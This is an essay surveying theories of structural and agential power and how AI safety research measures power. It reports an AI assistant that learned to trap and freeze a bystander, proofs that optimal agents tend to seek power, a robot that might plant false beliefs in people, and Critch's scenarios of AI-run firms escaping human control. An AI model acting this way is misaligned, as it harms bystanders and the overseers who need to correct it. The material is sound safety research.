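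Hayward (2018) later expanded her account of how structures affect people in *On structural power*, where she criticised the German philosopher Rainer Forst's view that people exercise power by giving others reasons to think or act in certain ways. She argued that social norms also influence people without their thinking about it, because norms set incentives that people internalise and produce practical know-how that people learn with their bodies. Someone who grew up in a segregated city may cross the road at a certain corner without having a conscious reason. Forst replied in *Noumenal power revisited* that his theory includes reasons that people act on without reflection. Hayward's revision makes structure depend less on conscious belief, but structure still consists of norms, so the revision doesn't fully meet Bates's third objection.

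Abizadeh's idea of structural power, which agents can have without doing anything, offers another way to describe the white suburb. Abizadeh argues that what people call privilege is often power of this kind. If councillors and estate agents anticipate what homeowners would like, the homeowners may have structural power even if they never attend a meeting. On this description, the suburb does have powerful agents, but they need not be to blame. Abizadeh claims that recognising such power serves all three of Morriss's purposes.

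### What depends on the word

Much of the dispute is about how to use the word "power". Lukes is right that people can study and contest a structural constraint without calling it a source of power. A sociologist who put the discriminating landlords in a chapter on power and the suburban moves in a chapter on structure could report every fact Hayward wants reported. Dowding (2008), in *Agency and structure*, likewise holds that the two kinds of account need not contradict each other. He thinks the choice between them shows what the writer is committed to changing.

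Lukes and Hayward also favour similar reforms. Hayward wants to challenge the autonomy of suburbs, and Lukes gives extending a decision-making body's authority over a wider area as an example of what powerful officials could do. Their reforms are similar because Hayward counts a constraint as relevant to power only if people could remedy it. If existing agents could do so, alone or in alliance, Lukes will say that they have power. Both then agree that the case involves power and disagree only about whether to attribute it to the zoning system or to those who could reform it.

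Vocabulary can still affect what people look for. According to Hayward, the Supreme Court under Earl Warren was willing to grant a remedy for a pattern of discriminatory effects, whereas later courts required proof that a public agent intended to discriminate. Lukes could join her in criticising the later test, which is much narrower than his because he doesn't require intention. But the example illustrates how an institution that looks for a guilty agent can leave a harmful pattern alone. Katrina illustrates the opposite risk. Neither author shows which mistake is more common, and finding out would require comparing actual inquiries.

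Lukes and Hayward disagree more substantially about people who could remedy a constraint together but have no means of acting together. Suppose forty suburbs ban flats, each because the others do, and no higher authority can overrule them. No council could house the region's poor by itself, so this may be a case of agentless disempowerment. But forty councils can negotiate, and Lukes would count them as powerful if they could realistically reach an agreement. Suppose instead that the obstacle is the separate choices of 400,000 households about where to live. Lukes attributes power to a collective only if it can overcome its coordination problems and act. Until the households can do that, he would say that the poor face a structural limit, whereas Hayward would say that they are subject to power.

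## The individualist reply: ability, luck and collective action

An individualist can accept everything Hayward says about households whose separate choices keep a region's poor in bad housing, and still hold that only agents have power. On this view, structures help explain how much power each agent has. The political theorists Peter Morriss, Brian Barry and Keith Dowding supplied the main parts of this reply, though they disagreed about some of them.

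### Ability and ableness

Morriss distinguishes two senses of "can". An ability is what a person could do if suitable circumstances arose, while ableness is what they can do in their actual circumstances. A pianist on a ship without a piano has the ability to play but not the ableness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar contrast between competence ("She can understand French") and opportunity ("She can understand French now that she's awake").

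Structure affects power mainly through ableness. If the only other factory in the fitter's town closes, he will still be as good at clearing jams, but he won't be able to take his skill elsewhere. The old woman in the valley can still ask for a train ticket in her own language, but the clerk won't understand her. An individualist can describe both losses as changes in what a person can do, and name the closure or the change of language as the cause, without attributing power to the labour market or the national language.

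Ableness is hard to measure, and many political scientists count resources such as money and votes instead. Morriss calls this the "vehicle fallacy", because a resource is only what a power rests on. Dowding (2008) replies in *Power, Capability and Ableness* that measuring resources relative to what others have avoids the fallacy. For example, £200,000 will win a house at auction only if no rival is willing and able to bid more. A measure of one bidder's power must therefore account for the distribution of wealth, which many theorists count as structure.

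Rules can affect power in a similar way. Dowding mentions studies of American state supreme courts which found that decisions go with the first voters more often when judges vote in order of seniority than when the order is reversed or random. An individualist would say that the senior judges have the extra influence and that the voting rule helps explain why.

The distinction leaves open how much of other people's conduct counts as part of a person's circumstances. If we hold everyone else's choices fixed, a committee member whose colleagues already agree with her seems able to get whatever she wants.

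### Power, luck and decisiveness

Barry answered in his 1980 article *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?* that such a person may only be lucky. Lukes and Haglund (2005) quote his definitions in *Power and Luck*. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is the amount by which trying increases that probability. Their sum is the probability of success for someone who tries. Power differs from both and increases with the amount of opposition a person could overcome.

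Suppose Ann and two colleagues sit on a committee that decides by majority vote, and Ann wants a new bus route. Her colleagues decide independently of each other. If Ann stays home and the other two disagree, they toss a coin.

| Chance that each colleague agrees with Ann | Luck: her chance if she stays at home | Her chance if she votes | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 9 points |
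| 50% | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 9 points |

Ann's luck rises as her colleagues come to agree with her, while her decisiveness rises and then falls. But her power is the same in every row, because she always has one of the three votes, and hers decides the outcome whenever the other two disagree. An observer who judged only by results might mistakenly think she controls the friendly committee.

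Dowding also holds that an actor's power does not change when other people's preferences do. He told the interviewer Zan Boag that his idea of luck came partly from attempts to measure voting power, in which a group may always seem to win even though its individual voters are not powerful. The same reasoning applies to states. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, but that does not make it more powerful.

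Some people are lucky in a regular and predictable way. Dowding calls a group systematically lucky if, because of how its society is structured, it gets what it wants without having to act. He admits that the phrase sounds odd and explains that he means something closer to fortune or destiny than to chance.

His main example is capitalists. Following the political scientist Adam Przeworski, he argues that elections and short time horizons prevent any government from moving to a socialist economy, so capitalists do not need to intervene. They may be powerful as well, but Dowding thinks that is a separate, empirical question. If somebody challenges their interests, only capitalists who are powerful, and not merely lucky, can respond. Barry objected to this use of his idea, and Dowding replied in *Resources, power and systematic luck* (2003).

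Systematic luck covers much of what other theorists call structural power. Dowding considers talk of the power of structures redundant or misleading, because a map of the power structure shows which agents have power within it. He divides agents' power into outcome power and social power. Outcome power is the ability to bring about outcomes or help to do so, much the same as "power to". Social power, a narrow form of "power over", is the ability to deliberately change other people's incentives in order to bring about outcomes. A family that moves to the suburbs for a bigger garden therefore exercises no social power over the people it leaves behind, even if many such moves harm their city.

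### The blame fallacy and a group that nobody opposes

Dowding uses the term "blame fallacy" for the inference that if some people are powerless, other people must be powerful and must be stopping them. Lukes rejects much the same inference, which he calls the paranoid fallacy. Dowding's main argument against it is that a collective action problem can prevent a group from getting what all its members want.

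Suppose twenty households share a private lane full of potholes. Each can pay £300 towards repairs, and each payment improves the lane by an amount worth £30 to every household, including those that don't pay. A household's gain is £30 for every household that pays, minus £300 if it is one of them.

| What one household does | No other household pays | Ten others pay | All nineteen others pay |
|---|---|---|---|
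| Pays | −£270 | £30 | £300 |
| Keeps its money | £0 | £300 | £570 |

A household is £270 better off if it keeps its money, whatever the others do. If the households decide separately and each considers only its own gain, nobody will pay and the lane will stay as it is. Yet every household would prefer all twenty to pay, since it would then gain £300 instead of nothing. Nobody opposes the repairs or profits from the potholes, so there is no powerful group behind the state of the lane.

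The households could solve the problem with a contract that binds them only if all twenty sign. Once nineteen have signed, the last household can secure the repairs by signing, and would give up £300 by refusing. The contract therefore gives each household a power it didn't have before. If a residents' association had once collected the money, but lapsed when its secretary moved away and nobody took over, every household would have lost some of its power to keep the lane in repair, without any of them gaining power over the others.

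Dowding argues that groups differ in their ability to mobilise because of their own properties, and that they may fail even when no other group opposes them. He discusses Gary, Indiana, a one-company town where US Steel polluted the air. Residents may well have felt that a local clean air policy would cost them jobs. National pollution controls would have removed that worry, because no town would have been at a disadvantage. If American steelmakers then lost business to foreign competitors, the controls would have to be worldwide. Dowding describes these as larger and larger collective action problems. But Gary is a less clear example than the lane, because US Steel had its own interest in the outcome and could presumably have reduced its pollution without waiting for the residents to organise.

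### Whether advantages that come with a position are luck

Lukes and Haglund accept that people may be lucky to hold powerful positions, as a woman who inherits a steel mill is lucky in her parents. But they deny that the advantages of owning the mill are also luck. Winning a lottery once is luck, but if members of the same family won every week, people would want to know who ran it. Lukes and Haglund think that "systematic luck" stretches the meaning of "luck" too far, and that appealing to chance or fate avoids explaining inequality.

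They also complain that Dowding leaves out history. Earlier uses of power helped create and maintain the roles people occupy, though these roles may look arbitrary at a given moment. As evidence, they compare income distribution and welfare provision in Scandinavia, which has a social democratic past, with those in other countries. They conclude that how much power capitalists have is partly a political choice.

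Power can also create collective action problems or make them worse. In the United States, companies that break labour law face mild penalties, and they can prolong a dispute until workers run out of resources. In the American South, racist attitudes kept striking white workers from joining black workers against mining companies. A payoff table doesn't show where the costs of acting came from. On the lane, £300 might be the ordinary price of gravel and labour, or the price charged by a contractor who has bought up all his rivals.

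Dowding can answer part of this. In *Power, Capability and Ableness*, he says that luck consists in the convergence or divergence of people's preferences, and that other structural features of society can help explain why preferences converge. Social scientists then have to explain systematic luck, and history may well be part of the explanation. He can also agree that employers' power explains why some workers fail to organise, since people commit the blame fallacy only when they assume this without checking. Lukes and Haglund agree that investigators have to show that power is present.

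They disagree about cases in which an investigator finds no deliberate use of power. Lukes and Haglund argue that investors exercise power over people they have never heard of when their decisions put those people out of work. They also count some failures to act as exercises of power, such as the American refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. In their view, a judge who declares a company bankrupt also exercises power, even though her personal wants should have no bearing on the case.

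These are good objections to Dowding's narrow definition of social power, and to defining power as getting what one wants. But they don't show that structures have power, because investors, governments and judges are all agents. In a 2021 reply to Dowding, Lukes argues that the willing acquiescence of dominated people, which Dowding explains by appeal to luck, probably results from power. He adds that power can be most effective when it is hardest to observe. That may be so, but it makes his claim about acquiescence hard to test.

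Abizadeh offers a test that would divide Dowding's systematically lucky people into two groups. People have power, even if they never act, when the outcomes would systematically vary with what they wanted, and they merely benefit when they would get the same thing whatever they wanted. For example, the owner of a giant corporation would move it abroad if taxes rose. He makes no threats, but the government keeps taxes low because it knows how such owners behave. Abizadeh counts him as powerful. By contrast, someone whose neighbour splashes water on their dry garden merely benefits, provided the neighbour would have done so whatever the gardener wanted. Abizadeh's concept is wider than the one in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, which measures agents' power over an outcome by how far they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs.

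The test is less convincing for another of Abizadeh's cases, a small business owner who can't move because of family responsibilities. He enjoys low taxes because hundreds of other small owners would leave if taxes rose. Abizadeh says this owner has power too. If small businesses came to need better educated workers, all the owners, including him, would want higher taxes to pay for schools, and the government would raise taxes to keep the mobile owners. But if he alone changed his mind, taxes would stay the same. In Barry's terms, he looks lucky to want the same things as people who can move. He counts as powerful only if we imagine the other owners' preferences changing along with his, and that seems to measure the power of small owners in general.

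### Cohen's locked room

Schmidt (2020), in *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, asks whether individualists can deal with a harder case, which the political philosopher G. A. Cohen described in 1983. Ten people are in a room with one heavy locked door and a single heavy key. Whoever takes the key to the door can open it and leave, but a gaoler has installed a device that lets only one person out, after which nobody inside can ever open the door again. As it happens, nobody tries to leave.

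Each of the ten is free to leave if none of the others does, but they are not free to leave together. Cohen called this collective unfreedom. He thought workers under capitalism were in a similar position, because any one of them might manage to leave the working class but they could not all do so.

Now imagine a second room where the door opens as often as anyone likes. In both rooms, each person could leave if the others stayed, so someone counting the people who are able to leave would count ten in each. Yet all ten can get out of the second room, whereas only one person can ever get out of Cohen's.

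An individualist can avoid this mistake by stating the condition on each person's power. In Cohen's room, each prisoner can leave only if nobody else has left, and ten such statements together imply that at most one will get out. Statements about the second room need no such condition. Facts about individuals are therefore enough to describe the difference, as long as they include how one person's exit affects the others.

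Hodgson would call this individuals plus structure, but it does not require a group with powers of its own. The ten are not a group agent either, and Schmidt notes that the philosopher Frank Hindriks would attribute freedom or unfreedom only to groups that can make decisions.

It is harder to say how much freedom each prisoner lacks. One proposal is that people are free to do something only if everyone in the group could do it together. None of the ten would then be free to leave. But the philosopher John Gray pointed out that telephone subscribers aren't unfree just because they can't all use the network at the same time.

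Matthew Kramer considers which things a person can do in combination. In the second room, a prisoner can leave without trapping anyone, but in Cohen's room she can leave only by trapping nine people. His theory implies that she has less freedom in Cohen's room, because leaving without trapping anyone is the more valuable option.

Schmidt answers with a variation in which nine prisoners are convicted felons and the tenth is innocent. If the door closed on the felons, they would serve the sentences they deserve, but the innocent prisoner would stay inside for life. She must wait two hours before she may leave. Her leaving would wrong nobody, so Kramer's argument doesn't apply, but for those two hours her freedom depends entirely on what the others choose to do.

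Schmidt's own solution relies on this dependence. He adopts a republican theory of freedom, best known from the philosopher Philip Pettit's work, on which people are less free if others have uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if the others never use it. In Cohen's room, each prisoner could shut in the other nine for ever, and a prisoner can prevent this only by leaving first, which shuts in the rest. Nobody has this power in the second room, so its prisoners are freer, both individually and in total. Telephone subscribers have little to fear, because many callers would have to act together to keep one person off the line.

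This shows that an individualist can rank the two rooms, but it seems to misidentify what is wrong in Cohen's. Suppose that in both rooms the prisoners lock the key away so that nobody can use it without everyone's consent. Each prisoner then depends on the other nine in both rooms, but they can all get out only in the second. The difference lies in the door, and it would remain if Cohen's room were a cave whose mouth would collapse behind the first person to leave, with no gaoler involved. Schmidt could still describe the difference, but only through each person's options, as Kramer does, and not through their power over one another.

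Schmidt has a better argument for assessing freedom person by person. If groups can be unfree in their own right, we have to decide which groups count. Everyone belongs to many groups, including the people who share their surname, and there is no obvious principle for choosing among them. An individualist can say that what a group can do together matters when it affects what its members can do.

He also points out that Cohen's room is not much like the working class, because a worker who leaves the class doesn't usually shut the others in. The philosopher Ian Carter argues that workers, as individuals, are less free than the bourgeoisie. Moving up takes hard work and austerity, which rule out many other things a worker might do, and a worker is less likely to succeed in joining the bourgeoisie than a member is to stay in it. Schmidt adds that a worker trying to move up may depend on university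 admissions officers, scholarship foundations and employers who are under little pressure to decide on merit.

Adding up what individuals can do alone overstates what the group can do in Cohen's room, where each person can get out but they can't all do so. The same method understates what the households on the lane can do, because none can bring about the repairs alone, but the twenty could if they had a way to bind themselves. An individualist can describe both cases correctly, but only by recording how each person's power depends on what the others do.

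## How AI safety measures power and where agents enter the formulas

AI safety researchers want to measure power so that they can notice if an AI system is acquiring too much of it and check that people keep enough. Most of their measures are agent-centred, meaning that a formula assigns an amount of power to a specified agent in a specified situation. Other people, firms and laws affect the result, but usually only as part of the situation.

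Suppose a traveller at a coach station must take one of eight coaches, each going to a different town, so she can bring about any of eight outcomes for sure. Identifying her choice takes three yes-or-no answers, since 2³ = 8, and she has 3 bits of power by two of the best-known measures.

### Influence over what happens next

The older of the two is empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* (2005) as a quantity that could guide any animal or robot, so designers would not have to write a new goal for each one. They noted that a bacterium does better with more sugar, a chimpanzee with higher social status and a person with more money, and suggested that all three gain options as a result.

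Counting an agent's possible actions isn't enough, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several. Klyubin and his colleagues therefore treated acting as a kind of signalling. The agent's actions are the message sent, and what its sensors later pick up is the message received. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *S*) is the average number of bits that the sensor reading *S* provides about the actions *A*. Empowerment is the largest value this can take over all the ways the agent might choose its actions:

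empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

The traveller reaches the maximum by picking each coach with probability 1/8. Anyone who then learns which town she is in can tell which coach she took, so her empowerment is 3 bits. If a strike stops four coaches, it falls to 2 bits. It also falls to 2 bits if the coaches run in pairs and each pair's drivers toss a coin to decide who goes to which of two towns. She can still end up in any of the eight towns, but learning which one only narrows down the coach she took to two possibilities.

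Empowerment belongs to the agent that acts and senses, and it counts only influence that the agent can perceive. A neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive the effect, it adds nothing to your empowerment. Everything else in the world, including the agent's own body, goes into a variable called *R*, for the rest of the system. In the traveller's case, *R* includes the drivers, the coach company and the law that requires it to carry anyone with a ticket. They affect her score only by changing the probability that a given coach takes her to a given town, so a landslide that closes four roads lowers her empowerment exactly as much as the strike does.

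Other people can also make an agent's surroundings harder to predict. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports that an agent loses empowerment when it interacts with another agent whose behaviour it cannot predict accurately, and that agents which maximise empowerment therefore avoid colliding with one another. Such a model treats a driver much like a reliable machine if he always follows the timetable, and as noise if he goes wherever he likes.

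### The best values an agent could attain

A second family of measures starts from rewards. A reward function assigns a number to every state of the world, and an agent's optimal value is the most reward it can expect to collect from a given state if it acts as well as possible. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues defined POWER, written in capitals, by averaging this value over many possible reward functions:

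POWER(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\*(*s*) is the optimal value from state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The fraction in front converts a total over time into an average per step.

Suppose each town's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the traveller stays wherever she goes. She always chooses the town with the highest reward. The highest of *k* such numbers is *k*/(*k* + 1) on average, so with eight towns to choose from, her POWER is 8/9. The strike leaves four towns and lowers it to 4/5. If only one coach were running, it would be 1/2. Each further option adds less to POWER than the one before, and POWER is not measured in bits.

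Turner and his colleagues had an AI system in mind as the bearer of power. They proved that, in many environments, the best course of action for most reward functions leads towards states with more POWER. This isn't true by definition. In a counterexample that Turner also included in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an action leading to a state with POWER of 3/4 is optimal for only a third of reward functions, while one leading to a state with POWER of 2/3 is optimal for two thirds.

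POWER assumes a single agent. Its only other input is a set of transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every action the agent could take in the current one. If the agent is a traveller and a ticket inspector would throw him off the coach, those probabilities already include the inspector's reaction.

Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli also used attainable values to restrain AI systems, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Their method gives the AI several auxiliary reward functions besides its real task and penalises any action that changes how well it could do on them, compared with a baseline action such as doing nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) restates the method. In one version, the penalty is

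*λ* × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)| ÷ Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the best the AI could do on auxiliary reward *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and *a*₀ is the baseline action. A larger *λ* makes the AI more cautious. The AI maximises its ordinary reward minus the penalty.

Suppose an AI dispatcher runs the coach station and has eight auxiliary rewards, each worth 1 if it gets a coach to a particular town. If it does nothing, it could still earn any of them, so the eight values add up to 8. Wrecking the only road to four of the towns reduces four values to zero and incurs a penalty of 4/8 × *λ*. Because the formula uses absolute differences, it also penalizes the dispatcher for gaining abilities. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, this helps avoid giving the AI a reason to manipulate or protect particular capabilities.

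But the power being measured is still the AI's. If the dispatcher stops accepting cash, a traveller without a bank card can't board any coach, yet the dispatcher can still send coaches to all eight towns and incurs no penalty. Heitzig and Potham likewise object that such measures record what an AI's actions rule out from the AI's perspective, not what people can do.

### From one person's goals to a population's power

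Heitzig and Potham want an AI system, which they call the robot, to maintain and increase human power, so people are the bearers of power in their formulas. The robot needs a model of how the world works, a list of goals each person might have, and a model of how that person would behave if they had each goal. Heitzig and Potham do not assume that the robot has information about what anybody actually wants.

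They begin with *C*, a person's capability to attain one goal. A goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they wanted. *C* is 1 if the world is already in such a state and 0 if events have ended without reaching one. Otherwise

*C*(*s*) = *γ* × expected *C*(*s*′)

where *s*′ is the next state. *C* is therefore the probability that the person would attain the goal if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. To calculate it, the robot has to assume something about everyone else. It assumes that they behave as its model predicts, averaged over all the goals they might have.

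Individual power combines a person's capabilities for all their possible goals:

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*^*ζ*

The exponent *ζ* is greater than 1, which makes reliable options count for more than uncertain ones. Heitzig and Potham argue that 2 is a natural choice. With eight sure options, the sum is 8 and the traveller has 3 bits. When pairs of drivers toss coins, each capability is 1/2 and its square is 1/4, so the sum is 2 and she has 1 bit, compared with 2 bits of empowerment.

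| At the coach station | Empowerment | POWER | Individual power (*ζ* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each coach goes to its own town | 3 bits | 0.89 | 3 bits |
| A strike stops four coaches | 2 bits | 0.80 | 2 bits |
| Pairs of drivers toss coins | 2 bits | 0.71 | 1 bit |
| All the coaches go to the same town | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Each coach goes to a town drawn by lot | 0 bits | 0.50 | −3 bits |

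These figures do not account for delay, and the eight towns are the only goals included. Heitzig and Potham normally require at least one goal that the current state already satisfies, which prevents individual power from being negative.

In Brian Barry's terms, *C* is the sum of a person's luck and decisiveness. If all the coaches go to the same town and the traveller happens to want to go there, her *C* for that goal is 1, although her choice makes no difference. But individual power adds up her capabilities for all eight towns, and the other seven are zero, so happening to want the town she would have reached anyway does not increase her power.

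Individual power also takes mistakes into account. Suppose the traveller has to find her coach in a crowded station, and her chance of boarding the right one is 9/(*k* + 8) when there are *k* coaches. That is 75 per cent with four coaches, 56 per cent with eight and 38 per cent with sixteen. Her individual power is about 1.17 bits with four coaches, 1.34 with eight and 1.17 with sixteen, so a robot trying to maximise it would offer her eight coaches. Her empowerment would keep rising, from 2 bits to 3 to 4, because it depends on what she could do rather than on what she is likely to do.

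The next step combines people. Heitzig and Potham write *P* for the power of the whole population at a given moment, and the first condition they impose on it is the axiom they name "Individualism": "*P*(*s*) depends only on" the individual powers of the humans in state *s*. Further axioms lead to the formula

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξ* *I*)

with one term for each person. The parameter *ξ* controls how strongly the formula favours the least powerful. With *ξ* = 1, two travellers with 3 bits each have a *P* of 2. If one of them has 6 bits and the other none, *P* falls to about −0.02. With *ξ* = 3, no gain to seven people who have 1 bit each can make up for an eighth person's loss of their only bit.

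Every additional person with limited power lowers *P*, so one traveller with 3 bits gives a *P* of 3, but eight such travellers give a *P* of 0. *P* therefore doesn't measure how much power people have as a group, and Heitzig and Potham suggest thinking of it as aggregate disempowerment with a minus sign. The robot's objective combines *P* over future moments and possible futures in a similar way, penalising uneven and uncertain power. The robot tends to choose actions that score well on this objective.

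Institutions and rules enter these formulas in several places, but never as bearers of power. Property law and timetables affect the transition probabilities, and customs affect the model of how people behave. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), a forerunner of the theory, gives each person default habits and fixed beliefs about what others will do, both of which reflect social norms. Money also matters because of how others respond to it. In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham think a person's power might grow in proportion to the money they can spend on paying others to choose in their favour.

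The formulas thus measure "power to". Heitzig and Potham say they did not investigate people's ability to influence what others can attain, which is a large part of "power over". Still, each person's score depends on what others do, and the robot could exploit this. If accurate beliefs about one another would lead people to a bad outcome, as in some collective action problems, the robot might give them false beliefs that help them attain more of their goals.

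In a footnote to the Individualism axiom, Heitzig and Potham mention that one could instead define "the *collective* power" of any group by its ability to attain collective goals, and base *P* on the scores of all groups. They do not develop the idea, but the coach station illustrates what it could add. Suppose the company will run a ninth coach, to a ninth town, if two travellers both ask for it. In the robot's model, each traveller has nine possible goals, and the other asks for the ninth coach only if that is her goal, which has a probability of 1/9. The ninth town then raises each traveller's individual power only from 3 bits to about 3.002, even though the two could get there for certain if they agreed to.

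Including every group avoids Schmidt's problem of choosing which ones count, but twenty households can form more than a million groups, and each would need its own list of goals.

### How far the measures agree

Since empowerment and individual power are both in bits and can give the same answer, it is tempting to use one in place of the other. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, proved how the two are related when one robot assists one person. They link them through what they call goal revelation, the number of bits that an observer of events would learn about which goal the person was pursuing. The result is a chain of bounds:

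*B* ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from the person's actual actions ≤ empowerment

*B* is a minimum that they calculate from individual power. If there are *N* equally likely goals and no course of events satisfies two of them, then

*B* = log₂ *N* − *h*(*e*) − *e* log₂(*N* − 1), where *e* = 1 − 2^*I*/*N*

Here *e* is an upper limit on how often an observer would misjudge the goal by assuming the person got what they wanted, and *h*(*e*) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability *e*. If *e* is so high that the observer might do no better than chance, *B* is zero.

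Each step in the chain has a fairly simple reason. If people usually attain what they pursue, an observer can infer their goals from the results. Goals influence events only through actions, so events cannot reveal more about the goals than the actions convey. Empowerment is a maximum over ways of acting, including the person's actual behaviour. When the eight coaches run normally, all four quantities are 3 bits.

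None of the inequalities can be reversed. In one of the paper's examples, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and the robot can enable either the moves that lead to the goals or a board of seven switches. With the board, she can flip one switch or none at each step. Eight choices at each of three steps give her 9 bits of empowerment, but she cannot reach any goal. With the moves enabled, she can reach one of the four goals at the first, second or third step, or never. That makes thirteen possible courses of events, or about 3.7 bits, so a robot that maximised her empowerment would enable the switches instead.

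Goal revelation can be misleading too. Suppose someone swaps the signs on the coaches so that no coach goes to the town it displays. A traveller who trusts the signs will never get where she wants to go. But an observer who knows about the swap can still infer where she wanted to go from where she ends up, so goal revelation remains 3 bits. Empowerment also remains 3 bits, but all her capabilities are zero.

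Ruiz-Serra and his colleagues also used simulations to compare the measures in situations not designed to separate them. They generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions leading to five possible outcomes with random probabilities. The chain held in all 50,000 states, as it had to. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the minimum *B* 0.274.

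The state with the most empowerment was also the one with the most goal revelation in 57.8 per cent of environments. Revelation and *B* picked the same state in 41.8 per cent. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this to a coin flip, which understates the agreement, because two random picks from fifty states would match only 2 per cent of the time. But the simulations included neither of the problems in their examples. There were no useless switches, because every outcome was a possible goal, and no one had swapped any signs. The measures may diverge much more easily when an assistant can choose between a useful interface and a useless one.

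They also offer a second minimum for goal revelation, which the operators of a deployed system could estimate from its records. The estimate requires the share of sessions in which people attained their goal and the average number of possible goals that each session satisfied. For example, if travellers reach the right one of eight towns on 80 per cent of journeys, and every journey ends in one of the eight, goal revelation is at least 1.7 bits. The operators would need to know what each person had been trying to do. Ruiz-Serra and his colleagues recommend this minimum only for monitoring, since rewarding a system for its score would corrupt the measurement.

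### One assistant and two people

An assistant that helps one person may hinder another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests this in small grid worlds containing a user, a bystander and an AI assistant. The user and the bystander move towards target squares, and each scores a point on reaching a target, after which a new one appears elsewhere. Boxes and walls can block their way. The assistant isn't given anyone's target, and learns by trial and error to maximise the user's empowerment.

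Yang and colleagues use a variant called effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between a person's actions and later states under a given way of acting, without taking the maximum. They define the bystander's disempowerment by comparing two assistants in the same world:

disempowerment = bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

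The reference assistant might act at random, for example. Each term is a discounted total over a whole run. The user and the bystander follow the same policies in both cases, so any difference must come from the assistant.

In the basic set-up, the assistant could push and pull adjacent boxes. It learned to free the user by pushing a box to the right, which blocked the bystander's way out of a hallway, and it never pulled the box back. It would have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. The bystander also lost empowerment when the assistant could only push boxes, and when it had no body and could move any box on the grid. In a fourth version, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four time steps, and it learned to do so more often as training went on. The assistant's objective did not mention the bystander. The researchers found significant losses in all four versions and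 with each of the four objectives they tried for the assistant.

They then made 110 variations of the basic layout by moving the targets, and the bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the target was in the hallway, which the assistant could no longer block. These numbers don't show how common the problem would be elsewhere, because the researchers designed the layout with a narrow hallway and started the user trapped in a corner. A later version of the paper reports disempowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of automatically generated environments, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even on the same layouts, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm.

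Yang and colleagues kept the simulated bystander's behaviour fixed to isolate the assistant's effect. That is reasonable, but a real bystander might shout or move the box back, so they measured what the bystander lost before anybody responded.

One possible remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost empowerment, this assistant increased it in 52 per cent and had no significant effect in the rest. But the user reached fewer targets than with an assistant that helped only them. The method would also be hard to apply in a crowd, because the assistant has to know what actions are available to each bystander.

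The sum satisfies the Individualism axiom because it depends only on the two people's separate scores. But it gives 6 bits for the user and none for the bystander the same value as 3 bits each, whereas Heitzig and Potham's *P* gives the equal split a much higher value.

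## Accounts of AI in which people lose control though no one takes it

In Yang and colleagues' grid worlds, we can attribute the bystander's loss of empowerment to the assistant. Some writers on AI describe much larger losses with no such culprit. In their accounts, companies and governments adopt AI for understandable reasons, and people end up unable to steer the economy or the state.

### A walk to a restaurant and a web of companies

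The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2021) starts *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* with a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Whoever is in front tends to choose the route, but different people may be in front at different times. Critch calls the walk a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues when something disturbs one walker, and agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who does which part. He adds that someone who wants to keep one walker away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind.

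Critch's stories about a "Production Web" show how people could end up somewhere none of them wanted to go, unlike the example of the walkers, who all want to reach the restaurant. In one story, technology companies sell software that helps managers make profitable decisions, and it soon does most of the managing itself. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another and replace their remaining staff, who receive generous retirement packages. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing, and nobody can easily sue the companies because American antitrust policy judges them by the welfare of consumers, who are getting plenty of cheap goods. By the time people are sure that the companies' goals endanger them, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy farmland, drinking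 water and oxygen, and people die out.

In one of Critch's variations, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies, and countries with strict rules have to relax them or lose importance. He also applies the idea to war. Two countries build AI systems to detect an attack, and each threatens to annihilate the other in response. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other they alert officials who have public orders to retaliate. In both versions a malfunction starts a catastrophic war, so involving the officials does not change the outcome.

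Critch wrote these versions to have the same ending, so they illustrate what he means by "robust" but are not evidence that real competition works this way. A reviewer who otherwise admired the post thought it assumed too much efficiency, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may turn against automation.

### Two explanations of the same disaster

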